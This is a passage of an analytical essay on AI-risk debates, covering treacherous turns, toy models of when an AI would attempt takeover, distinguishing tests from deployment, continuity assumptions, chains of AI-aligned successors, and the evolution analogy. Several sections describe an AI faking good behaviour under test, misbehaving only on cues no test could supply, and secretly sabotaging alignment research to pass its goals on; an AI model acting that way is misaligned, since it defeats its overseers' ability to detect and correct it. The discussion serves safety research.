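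*Context disaster* is partly an answer to John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar who had considered a "safety test objection" to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. The objection was that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment, make sure it was friendly, and only then release it. Danaher saw that Bostrom could reply that an unfriendly AI would also have reason to behave well during the test. But this reply made him uneasy, because it seemed to imply that no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and that a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its aims.

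In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this position to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists argue that God knows so much more than people do that an evil which looks pointless to us may have a point. In a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explains that they use this gap in knowledge to reject the ordinary inference that an evil is pointless because it looks pointless, and that their critics think this has devastating consequences for human knowledge. He finds parallels in the case for worrying about superintelligence.

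Yudkowsky's electron example is a good answer to Danaher, because it limits the doubt to cases where someone can say why the barrels differ. But it also means that evidence can bear on the doubt. Researchers worried that an AI will fake good behaviour can check whether a particular system understands its situation well enough to do so, and those worried about wider options can widen them a little and see what happens. Arbital also lists more mundane ways for the safety test to fail. For example, if no system that developers know how to build can pass a strict test, somebody may eventually lower the standard.

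Holden Karnofsky called a similar difficulty the King Lear problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Shakespeare's Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who act loving and flatter him while he is deciding their fate, then show their contempt as soon as they have power over him. Karnofsky's modern example is Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device worked. Nobody should run the equivalent of a road test on an AI that could disempower humanity, and the AI's internal workings may be too hard to understand for inspection to reveal the cheating.

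Better AI systems have eased Karnofsky's lab mice problem, because researchers can now study deception in systems that are able to deceive. They don't ease the King Lear problem in the same way, because Lear's daughters couldn't show what they would do with a kingdom until they had one.

### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

One commenter on Barak's review used a toy model to show how gradual progress might lead to a takeover attempt without warning. In the model, an AI's chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI knows its current chance. It will act once the chance reaches 23 percent, so the developers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and the AI tries to seize power on day 23.

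An AI's behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden jump in its abilities, because it either attempts a takeover or doesn't. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, continued obedience at 23 and a failed attempt at zero. With a 20 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth 20 on average, so the AI obeys. Once the chance rises to 24 percent, an attempt is worth 24, so the AI makes one, even though its preferences haven't changed. If it valued obedience at 99 instead, because it was nearly content or expected much better odds later, it would wait until its chance passed 99 percent.

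The commenter then supposes that the developers use deception and extra security to make the AI overestimate its chance of success by five percentage points. The AI that acts at 23 percent now makes its attempt on day 18, when its true chance is 18 percent. The developers will probably contain it and can then study what went wrong. An AI that waits for 99 percent acts when its true chance is 94 percent, so the developers have very little hope of containing it.

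| The AI acts when it believes its chance is | True chance of success without the countermeasure | True chance with the countermeasure | Developers' chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 23% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 6% |

The countermeasure makes a difference of five points in every row, so the AI's threshold matters much more, and the developers don't know what that threshold is. An AI that acts at 23 percent would probably fail and expose itself even if nobody had deceived it. The commenter also doubts that developers will be able to measure the AI's estimate of its own chances, which would make it hard to know whether they had changed that estimate. Even the contained AI is dangerous to study. If each experiment carried an independent 18 percent risk of takeover, four of them would carry a combined risk of about 55 percent. A fix might then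 raise the threshold by only a few days.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI waits until its chance of success reaches a fixed threshold. The commenter mentions an AI that instead tries in proportion to that chance, making a slight effort on day 1, a larger one on day 10 and a serious one on day 50, which would give developers plenty of warning. The commenter calls this an "insanely bad strategy", and a skilled planner would avoid it, but a system needn't be a skilled planner in every situation. The result also depends on the AI judging its chances accurately. An AI that overestimated them by 30 percentage points would act when it believed its chance was 99 percent but the true figure was 69 percent, and one whose errors varied from day to day might act almost at random.

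The model also includes only one AI. Barak points out that there will be many copies, from several companies, and that developers may detect some even if all of them calculate correctly. If each of 100 copies had an independent 2 percent chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87 percent. But copies of the same AI may not be independent, since whatever makes one cautious is likely to make the others cautious too.

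The argument also assumes that the AI is patient. An AI that expects its developers to replace it with a system that has different goals will lose its chance if it waits, so it might act on a 10 percent chance of success. Barak finds it implausible that one model would care only about taking over, identify with its successors, and lie in wait until a later generation acts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, asked him to suppose that misaligned systems were allied and didn't mind which of them took power. Each would then have a reason to leave the attempt to a stronger successor.

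Greenblatt adds a version with two levels of capability. Above level X, misaligned systems can reliably hide their misalignment, and above a much higher level Y, they can take over. Researchers could study openly misaligned systems only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. Systems just below X, which might seem the best ones to study, would often escape detection, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether a remedy had removed the bad intentions or made the systems better at hiding them. Greenblatt calls this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and he still thinks researchers will probably be able to study such behaviour in advance.

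Barak's broader answer is that dangerous tendencies would cause increasingly large accidents long before anything could kill everyone. One reply in the same discussion is that current methods make failures rarer without limiting how bad they can be. If so, a record of small and increasingly rare failures wouldn't rule out a very large one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be fast. He doesn't expect to see an AI seize its company's data centre, cause trouble and get caught before some other AI succeeds. If he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think developers had several opportunities to learn.

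### Why a test differs from the real thing

The toy model doesn't explain how an AI would know that an opportunity was real. A test of an untrusted system has to be harmless, so its designers limit what the system can affect. A useful deployment can't be harmless in the same way, because a system that can do valuable work in the world can usually do some damage too. Some safety researchers call this difference the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. Making tests more realistic doesn't remove it. For example, developers can copy data from past deployments and convincingly simulate a bank's replies, but a safe test can't let the system move real money.

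A system that wanted to exploit the difference could do so without classifying every situation correctly. It could behave well whenever it was in doubt, and misbehave only in response to something that could not have appeared in a test. This might be a detail the testers forgot, such as a date a year in the future, or evidence accumulated over months of work, which no short test could supply. If one real opportunity in a thousand was both recognisable and useful for seizing power, the system could pass every test and miss the other 999 without giving up its aim.

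Measuring whether a system can tell tests from deployment is difficult for the same reason. Researchers have to deploy the system before they can compare its behaviour in the two. They could instead build a fake test and a fake deployment and see whether the system treats them differently, but a capable system could recognise both as tests and behave well in both. A partial solution is to make the two fakes easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment would be. If the system can't distinguish the fakes, it should also be unable to distinguish the real ones. But researchers then need reason to believe that the real ones are harder to tell apart, and a signal they have overlooked could make it easy. The system might also deliberately act as if it can't distinguish the fakes.

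None of this means that present systems can do it. Researchers may be able to put an upper bound on a limited system's ability to recognise tests, and improve the tests until it can't recognise them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that models performed near chance at distinguishing test transcripts from real deployment. That is useful evidence about those models, but a model can score near chance on average and still confidently recognise a few unusual cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where they did the work, also warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its current methods might not catch them.

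### Does a new situation mean new behaviour?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, accepts that situations where mistakes are survivable differ from those where they aren't, but he argues that the two might be alike in the ways that matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. He argues that anyone who points out that a safety measure can't be tested under the conditions where it must work also needs to explain what about those conditions would make it fail.

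Shlegeris thinks it is foolish to assume that AI systems won't act against people once they have the means to take over, just because they didn't while they lacked the means. He reasons that the systems might already be working against their developers, who would then see a problem only when it was too late. If the systems aren't adversaries, he sees much less reason to expect trouble when they gain the means. He therefore wants to establish that they aren't adversaries before giving them so much power, which would make the untested step less frightening.

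One reply in the discussion under Barak's review is that the relevant feature is obviously the incentive to defect, which a system has if it could confidently take over and mostly lacks if it couldn't. This is a better reason for doubt than a mere change of setting, such as shipping a machine to Australia, which creates no such incentive. Still, an incentive affects only a system that wants what the new option offers. A person who doesn't want to be a dictator can live next to an unguarded palace for years without trying to seize power. Shlegeris's approach has a different difficulty, because tests are one of the main ways to establish that a system isn't an adversary, and a competent adversary would try to pass them.

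Yudkowsky has also argued that many things would change at once. AI systems might become smarter than any individual and then than humanity as a whole, the previous generation of AI might write the next one, and options that never came up in training might appear. He imagines two dozen such changes. Attentive researchers notice earlier versions of twelve, and they foresee another six and deliberately reproduce them for study, which leaves six surprises. Yudkowsky concludes that if those surprises break a third of the researchers' tested solutions, everyone dies. Shlegeris doubts the premise, because machine learning doesn't normally produce that many large discontinuities together.

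A different objection is that the argument resembles what Yudkowsky himself has called the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any outcome looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps. If 24 changes each had an independent 95 percent chance of causing no disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 29 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, each would need a chance of 99.6 percent, which sounds implausibly high. Programs can draw good pictures, though a sceptic could have argued by similar reasoning that they never would, because they would have to get hands, birds, colour and composition all right. These successes aren't independent, since a network that learns to handle one is more likely to handle the others.

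Multiplying probabilities is valid as long as each one takes account of the steps before it. If a development team has got through ten changes without harm, that should raise confidence in the eleventh, but it also matters how the team did it. A team that prevented problems before they arose has shown the skill it will need when a first failure would be fatal. If the team instead repaired each problem after it appeared, its record is a reason to expect that it will also notice the fatal problem too late.

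Yudkowsky's ending also assumes that developers need all of their solutions to work. If they had three monitoring systems, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one still worked, but only a 30 percent chance that all three did. When a single alarm is enough to shut the AI down, 96 percent is the relevant figure. But a critic who has argued that successes tend to occur together can't simply assume that these monitors fail independently. If one change, such as a new way of reasoning that no monitor can read, would defeat all three, the chance of having a working alarm falls to two thirds.

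## What critics assume instead: several kinds of continuity

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares claim that developers will build many slightly weaker AI systems before they build one that could take over, and can learn from those weaker systems. They rarely claim that anyone could safely test a system by giving it a real chance to take over. Some alignment researchers think much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from differing intuitions about whether these intermediate systems will exist.

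In mathematics, a step function can jump straight from zero to one. A very steep slope looks much the same on a graph, but it passes through every value in between. If capability follows a slope, some system must at some moment be halfway up it. Suppose developers keep testing a model on deception tasks while they train it. If its ability to deceive follows a slope, a single training step can't turn a hopeless deceiver into one that can fool everyone. At some stage the model would deceive people clumsily, and developers could catch it, try out remedies and show sceptics what they had found.

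A *continuity assumption* is the premise that some stated quantity changes by small steps, so that intermediate cases exist and people can study them. Critics rely on several such premises and often run them together:

- capability grows by small steps;
- the systems in between last long enough to study;
- propensity changes smoothly as capability grows;
- failures grow in size before any of them is fatal;
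- each generation of AI systems can help align the next.

People who accept one of these claims tend to accept the rest, but one can be true while another is false. For example, a car can gain speed smoothly and still lose its grip on the road suddenly.

### Small steps in capability

Barak argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that AI capabilities have so far grown continuously, though exponentially, and that people should expect this to go on. He also doubts that there will be one moment when AI becomes superhuman. A model that matches a person's exam score usually doesn't match that person at other work, so different skills will pass the human level at different times.

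In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and replies that there has been plenty of time in between. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length from a review by the philosopher Will MacAskill, who accepts that AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years, but points out that this is still much slower than the "days or seconds" Yudkowsky once considered.

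Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody will be able to draw a smooth curve through events afterwards, but they doubt that people will be watching the right curve beforehand. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2021. Christiano had written that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain 95 percent of the technology and have less than a tenth of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, for example, there was a reactor that was almost critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes.

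Christiano expects smooth progress because people build AI to be useful. Engineers tend to make steady progress on whatever they are trying to improve, while other features of a technology can change abruptly. This is a good reason to expect AI's value to its customers to grow steadily, but a weaker reason to expect the same of its ability to seize power, which companies aren't trying to improve and may not measure well.

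Soares has also argued that the steepest gains will come from new kinds of systems rather than from further progress by existing ones. Barak replies that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, it is probably further away, and today's methods are less dangerous than people fear. A participant in the discussion answers that both existing and new methods could lead to superintelligence, and that a new method might arrive at any time. Barak thinks this makes the argument unfalsifiable, because it supposes an unknown breakthrough that builds on today's capabilities but defeats today's alignment methods.

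Training methods sometimes change greatly within a single generation of models. A participant in Collier's later exchange with her critics counted three such changes between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors: training with access to tools, training on problems with checkable answers, and training on large amounts of AI-generated data. Whether these are small steps depends on what one measures, because a chart of benchmark scores could stay fairly smooth while the training that shapes a model's goals changed a great deal.

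### Enough time in between

Byrnes has described a scenario, which he doesn't consider realistic, to show how little a smooth curve might help. Someone invents a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow. On the first day of training, the system goes from random numbers to the level of a preschool child. On the second day, it reaches superintelligence. It passes through every level in between, but stays at none for more than a few minutes.

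One answer is that developers control the training, so they could pause a run partway through and spend a year studying the system they had. How capability grows with training effort therefore matters more than how quickly it grows in calendar time. Even if capability rose steeply over 24 hours, an automatic check that halted training whenever the curve became too steep would make the rise manageable. The check could not interrupt a truly discontinuous jump, which has no intermediate stage at which to stop.

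The answer assumes that developers would have the check in place and be willing to stop. Optimists suggest that smaller accidents would already have taught developers to be careful, or that AI would become persuasive enough to frighten people before it became generally superhuman. Byrnes expects competition between companies to prevent a pause, though he grants that a thirty-year transition would be very different from a two-year one.

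Suppose it takes three months to find an alignment problem, fix it and test the result. Two years would allow eight such rounds, and thirty years would allow 120. Safety research might also have to keep up with faster progress in AI. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at the current rate. Unless AI also sped up the safety work, capabilities would then advance during each three-month round by as much as they now do in nine to 15 months.

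Greenblatt adds, in the discussion under Barak's review, that developers may have few systems to study. Capable models are expensive to train, and what researchers learn from one may not apply to another. Scheming systems, which hide their aims while waiting for an opportunity, would also try to avoid being studied. Researchers could train schemers whose goals conflict with one another's, since these would have more reason to take risks or accept deals. But that would take more time and computing power when companies were in the greatest hurry.

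Collier gives a reason to expect a longer interval in her reply to critics. She argues that no particular level of intelligence guarantees the ability to take over the world, because success also depends on how the world responds. Many takeover stories involve advanced bioengineering, for instance, and biologists have told her that this would require repeated experiments that take a long time to set up. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI systems surpass human experts but can't overthrow humanity alone. If she is right, governments could extend the interval by strengthening defences, and companies could shorten it by giving AI systems control of laboratories and infrastructure.

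### Smooth changes in propensity

Barak describes the future as a sequence of models, M1, M2 and so on, with growing capabilities and no clear point at which one becomes a superintelligence. He expects their tendency to act covertly and pursue misaligned goals to change continuously too. It might grow, shrink or stay the same, but he thinks people could observe it long before the models became superintelligent. For it to go unnoticed, many generations of models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

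The assumption that behaviour changes smoothly with capability is stronger than the assumption that capability grows smoothly. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100, and each new generation adds five points. If each point changes the rate of sabotage by at most 0.1 percentage points, a new model's rate will be within half a percentage point of its predecessor's. But if models never attempt sabotage below 80 and always attempt it from 80 upwards, the rate jumps without warning from 0% at 75 to 100% at 80, although capability has again grown by only five points.

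Yudkowsky expects something like the second case because a system's incentives change as it gets better at concealment. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagines an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because they would probably notice. A later AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason to hold back. Operators might even be pleased when an earlier system first began to avoid actions they disliked, because they would mistake its caution for good character.

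Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), replies that training works against systems that hide what they can do, because developers constantly reward impressive performance and gradient descent removes systems that hold back. Before any AI can design molecular machines, developers will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument that developers will know roughly how capable their systems are. It is weaker evidence about the systems' intentions, because a system that was patiently planning a takeover could do impressive work every day until it had the chance.

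Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance too. He accepts that unsolved deception could hide other problems, but thinks that if researchers solve it, they can then study whatever it was hiding. He also argues that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence increases, so the training never has to carry over across a drastic change. This works only if training accompanies the gains in capability, so it would help much less if, as Soares expects, many gains came from a system's own study and reflection.

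### Is judging easier than doing?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge offers a reason to expect good propensities to survive as capabilities grow. He starts from a common way of training language models on human preferences, in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. A paper on this method conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge argues that this reflects the general fact that it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about.

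He points out that the reward model is often only a small network, or even a single layer, attached to a much larger one. Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding it. Young children know when things have gone wrong for them, even in unfamiliar situations, but they are much worse at putting things right. A judge can also cautiously treat any doubtful outcome as bad, whereas an agent has to handle uncertainty well to achieve anything. Finally, people write a great deal about their values, so a language model learns about those values as it learns about the world.

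In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes summarises this side of the debate and adds an example of his own. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but is firmly against making one. People can thus have preferences about things nobody can do yet, and an AI that learned those preferences could apply them to options far beyond its present abilities.

Millidge's argument makes it likely that a very capable AI would understand what people want, but Soares expects that too. He predicts that the AI will pursue something else anyway. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how training gives an agent its values. He also warns that a powerful model trained against a weaker reward model could learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

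Byrnes therefore asks whether a seemingly obedient system wants to obey, or wants something that has so far led to the same behaviour. People who enjoy beautiful views once had to climb hills to see them, but can now also play a video game set in a beautiful landscape. Their taste for views has stayed the same, but someone who had only watched them climb might have thought they wanted exercise. If an AI kept inventing new options for itself, its choices could reveal many such misunderstandings about what it wants.

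*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates Soares's point that a system can repair faults in its reasoning but may not repair faults in its goals. A model that has wrongly learned that the answers to logarithm problems usually begin with 2 might unlearn this when its simulation of a bridge gives absurd results. But if training has taught it both to be nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it, no failed calculation will show that the second desire is a mistake. A model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended would have a reason to remove that desire, but developers would first have to make it want this reliably.

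Christiano partly agrees with this side, although he rejects much of Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks an AI is more likely to learn an accurate model of its environment than a general habit of being nice. One can therefore expect smooth progress in capabilities without accepting Millidge's conclusion. Ease of judgement may be more useful outside the system, where people or other AIs can check proposals they couldn't have produced themselves.

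### One critical try, and the attempts before it

Christiano argues that developers can learn from experiments before the first critical try, because researchers already have some sources of feedback. They can create small examples of alignment failure and try to fix them. They have standards that their tools for interpreting neural networks don't yet meet, so they can tell whether the tools are improving. They also have theoretical questions that they can't yet answer.

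But Christiano concedes that engineers usually solve a problem because their product fails until they do, whereas a company can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment. Its ordinary failures may therefore not force it to find a solution that would hold for a system capable of takeover. He concludes that the need to succeed on the critical try makes alignment much harder for institutions, but not so much harder as a scientific problem. Even a long series of informative experiments might not prevent a takeover if companies could ignore the results and still sell their products.

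If alignment is failing, Barak expects the harm from accidents to grow exponentially, much as AI's capabilities have, but he doesn't promise that people will respond. If AI turns out badly, he expects humanity to have "had many shots and missed them all". Some optimists go further and argue that no new model will have an overwhelming advantage, because training requires a lot of capital and progress is smooth. They would treat a misaligned model as engineers treat a collapsed bridge, by studying what went wrong before building the next one.

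Collier draws a similar conclusion in her review. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if it is also fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Max Harms, who works at MIRI, denies that this follows in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares the situation to a killer asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflection. People have learned a lot that would help from building many spacecraft, but they still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid. In the same way, failures with weaker AI give developers experience of a related and probably easier task.

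Harms also thinks Collier misreads Yudkowsky as saying that present research is irrelevant, when his view is that it is insufficient. Collier answers that the book has to prove much more than she does, because it argues that everyone will die, while she claims only that humanity might be fine because progress will be gradual. She also asks what is supposed to be new about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover. If its dangerous behaviour is a stronger version of what existing models do, research on those models should help contain it.

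Harms is right about the number of attempts, but the asteroid analogy doesn't show how likely the attempt is to succeed. If space agencies had already deflected fifty smaller asteroids, a single attempt at the large one would be much less frightening. Harms accepts that a long, slow period of exposure to weaker systems would help. The number of attempts can't settle the remaining dispute, which is about how closely the earlier cases resemble the final one.

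Failures may also happen suddenly. A participant in the discussion of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* mentions the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. A seal either holds back the hot gas or lets it escape. But engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and managers launched anyway. The case supports both Barak's view that disasters have precursors and his worry that people may explain them away.

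Even if a system's goals stayed the same as it grew more capable, its earlier behaviour wouldn't guarantee a warning. As in Yudkowsky's story of the AI that wanted smiles, a flaw harmless in a weak system can be fatal in one with more options. A commenter on Barak's review adds that this could happen even if alignment methods carried over perfectly and the stronger system's goals differed from humanity's by the same small amount as the weaker one's.

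### A chain of aligned systems

In the review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, MacAskill asks whether humans can align or control a system slightly below AGI. If they can, he asks whether humans and that system together can align AGI, and then whether all of them can align something slightly better. He thinks that whether humans can align a strong superintelligence is the wrong question, because they would never have to oversee a vastly superior mind without help.

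Christiano also expects AI to help with alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous, at first in small ways, by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. Others add that a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor could help to give it good values early, while it is still easy to supervise.

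The chain's reliability depends on all of its steps. If there are 20 steps, and each preserves alignment with probability 0.98 given that the earlier ones did, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. Errors matter less if developers notice and correct them before building the next system.

| Share of errors that developers correct in time | Probability that alignment survives 20 steps |
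|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Half | 82% |
| 90 percent | 96% |
| 95 percent at the first step, falling steadily to zero at the last | 81% |

In the last row, the chance of getting through the first ten steps is about 95 percent, but for the next ten it is only 86 percent. A good record early in the chain would therefore overstate its reliability later, when the systems would be harder to check.

Dividing progress into smaller steps doesn't necessarily help. If developers took 40 steps instead of 20, each with half the risk of error, the chance of success would still be about 67 percent. If halving each step cut its risk to a quarter, the chance would rise to 82 percent. Smaller steps help if they make errors disproportionately rarer or give developers more opportunities to catch them.

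These figures can be used as values of the carry-over probability *t* from the first system to the last. If a system that lost its alignment would be dangerous with probability 0.6, the overall probability of danger would be about 20 percent with no corrections and about 2 percent if developers corrected nine errors in ten. This assumes that the first system is aligned and that any error developers miss remains.

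That last assumption may be realistic, because a misaligned system could sabotage the research it was supposed to help with. It wouldn't need to be capable of taking over itself, because it could secretly give its own goals to a more capable successor and leave the takeover to that system. The sabotage could be as simple as reversing the results of a few experiments. Developers could use older models and independent teams to check the work, but those checks would be weaker if the models shared the same flaw.

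Sceptics at MIRI doubt that the chain would get far even without sabotage. They expect that AI systems weak enough to be safe will either be as baffled by alignment as their developers are or confidently lead those developers in the wrong direction. Systems capable enough to solve the problem may also be capable enough to see that solving it isn't in their interest. Christiano replies that people can often verify an answer they couldn't have found. This is convincing for a proof or a program that has to pass clear tests, but less so for a claim that some method will keep a more capable system aligned, because the decisive test would require that system.

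The steps may also become harder. Suppose each new model can complete tasks twice as long as its predecessor could. A two-hour model is then one hour ahead of its predecessor, but a 200-hour model is 100 hours ahead. Some researchers conclude that it will get harder for each model to oversee the next. Others reply that the ratio stays the same, so the gap that matters may be constant. Which view is right depends on what makes oversight difficult, and task length doesn't measure that.

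### Which premises the inference needs

Weaker systems are good evidence about stronger ones only if their propensities are similar. Smooth growth in capability ensures that there are intermediate systems to study, but it doesn't ensure this similarity. It also isn't strictly necessary, because an AI with good goals might keep them through a sudden jump in capability, as AlphaZero kept its objective. Gradual progress makes it easier to check whether an AI is keeping its goals, provided that developers have time to check and the system isn't hiding its aims.

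The further claim that developers will be able to repair what goes wrong also requires that they have enough time and that they discover the problem, either through failures that people survive or through earlier AI systems that they can trust. They don't need both. A reliable chain of AI assistants could expose problems before they caused any public disaster, and small disasters could teach developers a lot without such a chain. But both sources depend on how AI systems behave when they could benefit from concealing something.

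The two sides also need different degrees of confidence in these premises. Collier can defend her claim that humanity might be fine if there is a reasonable chance that the premises hold. Someone who relies on them to justify building superintelligence needs that chance to be very high. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of disaster, need it to be very low, and the possibility of a patient schemer doesn't show that the chance is that low.

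## Whether human evolution is evidence for a sudden jump

Nobody has watched an AI system cross the threshold, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for a precedent in human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that help to spread copies of themselves. An organism's *inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well it spreads its genes, counting its own offspring and the extra offspring it helps its relatives to raise. Selection shaped apes to score well on this measure for millions of years. One lineage then gained general competence in a very short time by evolutionary standards. But when humans became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

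In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, genetic fitness to whatever developers reward, and humans to the AI system. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, gives the usual reason for taking the analogy seriously, which is that evolution is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence".

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from human evolution that capability can grow abruptly, and that a process that selects hard for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. Either conclusion could be true without the other. If humans had risen just as fast but had kept maximising their fitness, their history would support only the conclusion about capability. The 2025 book relies more on the conclusion about goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize complains that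 the book supports its prediction of alien goals with this analogy rather than a theory that data could refute.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that humans went through a sharp left turn, but argues that it happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. He makes this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

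On Pope's account, what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly. Human culture allowed some of each generation's learning to survive. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A person would then make about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would keep the equivalent of 120,000 updates per generation and advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

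The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If culture kept only one part in ten million, it would still be about 120 times faster. Pope therefore sees no need to suppose that brains suddenly became much better. He thinks they improved smoothly, and that this made little difference until people could build on what their parents knew.

Pope sees no similar untapped source of improvement for AI developers. They would have one if they trained millions of tiny models, threw away what the models learned, and used the results only to adjust the design of the next batch. Instead, they put most of their computing power into a single large training run. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 of the computing power, and he doubts that all of OpenAI's preliminary tuning combined used as much as the final run.

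Developers waste some of the computing power spent on earlier models when they train a new one from scratch, but each generation uses far more than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together will have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one, so even perfect reuse would add little.

Pope argues that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees no reason why the inner learner would have to be billions of times stronger, since being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. Pope answered that he was describing only a repeat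 of what happened to humans. That makes the list defensible, but it then rules out very few other ways a sudden jump could happen.

Reasoning models have since made the comparison a little closer. A model working on a hard problem can produce a very long chain of written reasoning, which somewhat resembles the learning an animal does in its lifetime. But developers can train on the content of the reasoning, whereas natural selection has no access to an animal's memories. The model also begins each problem with everything it has learned about human values, while a newborn has to learn them.

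Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, by either of two routes:

- AI systems contribute to AI research, and progress turns sharply upwards when they begin to contribute more than people do.
- AI systems seek out new training data for themselves, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments.

Pope expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, and he thinks researchers can already experiment with early forms of both. He also expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the 88 pairs will conflict catastrophically. A new architecture might upset an alignment method's settings, but ordinary engineering could fix that. His main exception is interpretability, which depends on a network's internal structure. He ran no experiment, but points out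 that anyone could test a pair chosen at random. He worries more about models choosing their own training data than about automated research, because data shape a model's values much more than architecture does.

Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble human culture, since people also worked out better ways to teach one another and created lessons for their children. He adds that compatibility at today's level of capability is weak evidence of compatibility at much higher levels, where he expects the methods to fail. He also doesn't find a takeoff lasting a few years reassuringly gradual, since industrial civilisation took centuries and agricultural civilisation took millennia. Pope replied that speed alone doesn't make a sharp left turn, because alignment also has to break down. That is fair, but it doesn't refute Mowshowitz's point about speed.

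### Passing knowledge on and building on it

Pope's argument works only if he has explained the human jump correctly, which some critics doubt. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn by teaching their young or letting them imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it, which could support a lot of imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had ways to do it, it is odd that evolution made so little use of them.

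One reply is that these channels are far weaker than speech. A young monkey can copy an action without learning why it works, and a dam doesn't teach a beaver to build another. But even if chimpanzees preserved only a millionth of what each generation learned, Pope's calculation would make their culture 1,200 times faster than their genes, and chimpanzees have had no takeoff. So transmission can't be enough for a takeoff, and each generation also has to improve on what it receives.

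The decisive event may instead have been the start of culture. Once each idea spread, on average, to more than one further person, ideas could multiply and compete without waiting for genetic change. Through this new search process, people discovered fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. The process might have begun by luck. One critic imagines a spell of exactly 128 bits that gives anyone who recites it a 50 percent advantage in fitness. Human ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits for a long time before anyone found the right ones, and the jump would then have come without warning. The example is invented, but nobody knows enough about early culture to rule out something similar.

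Byrnes makes a related criticism: Pope explains how people pass ideas on but says little about how they select good ideas and build on them. Pope expects no jump from the sharing of ideas, because language models already absorb ideas on a human scale. But a system that shared ideas without being able to judge them would mostly accumulate nonsense. Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data and no software to check their proofs, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense.

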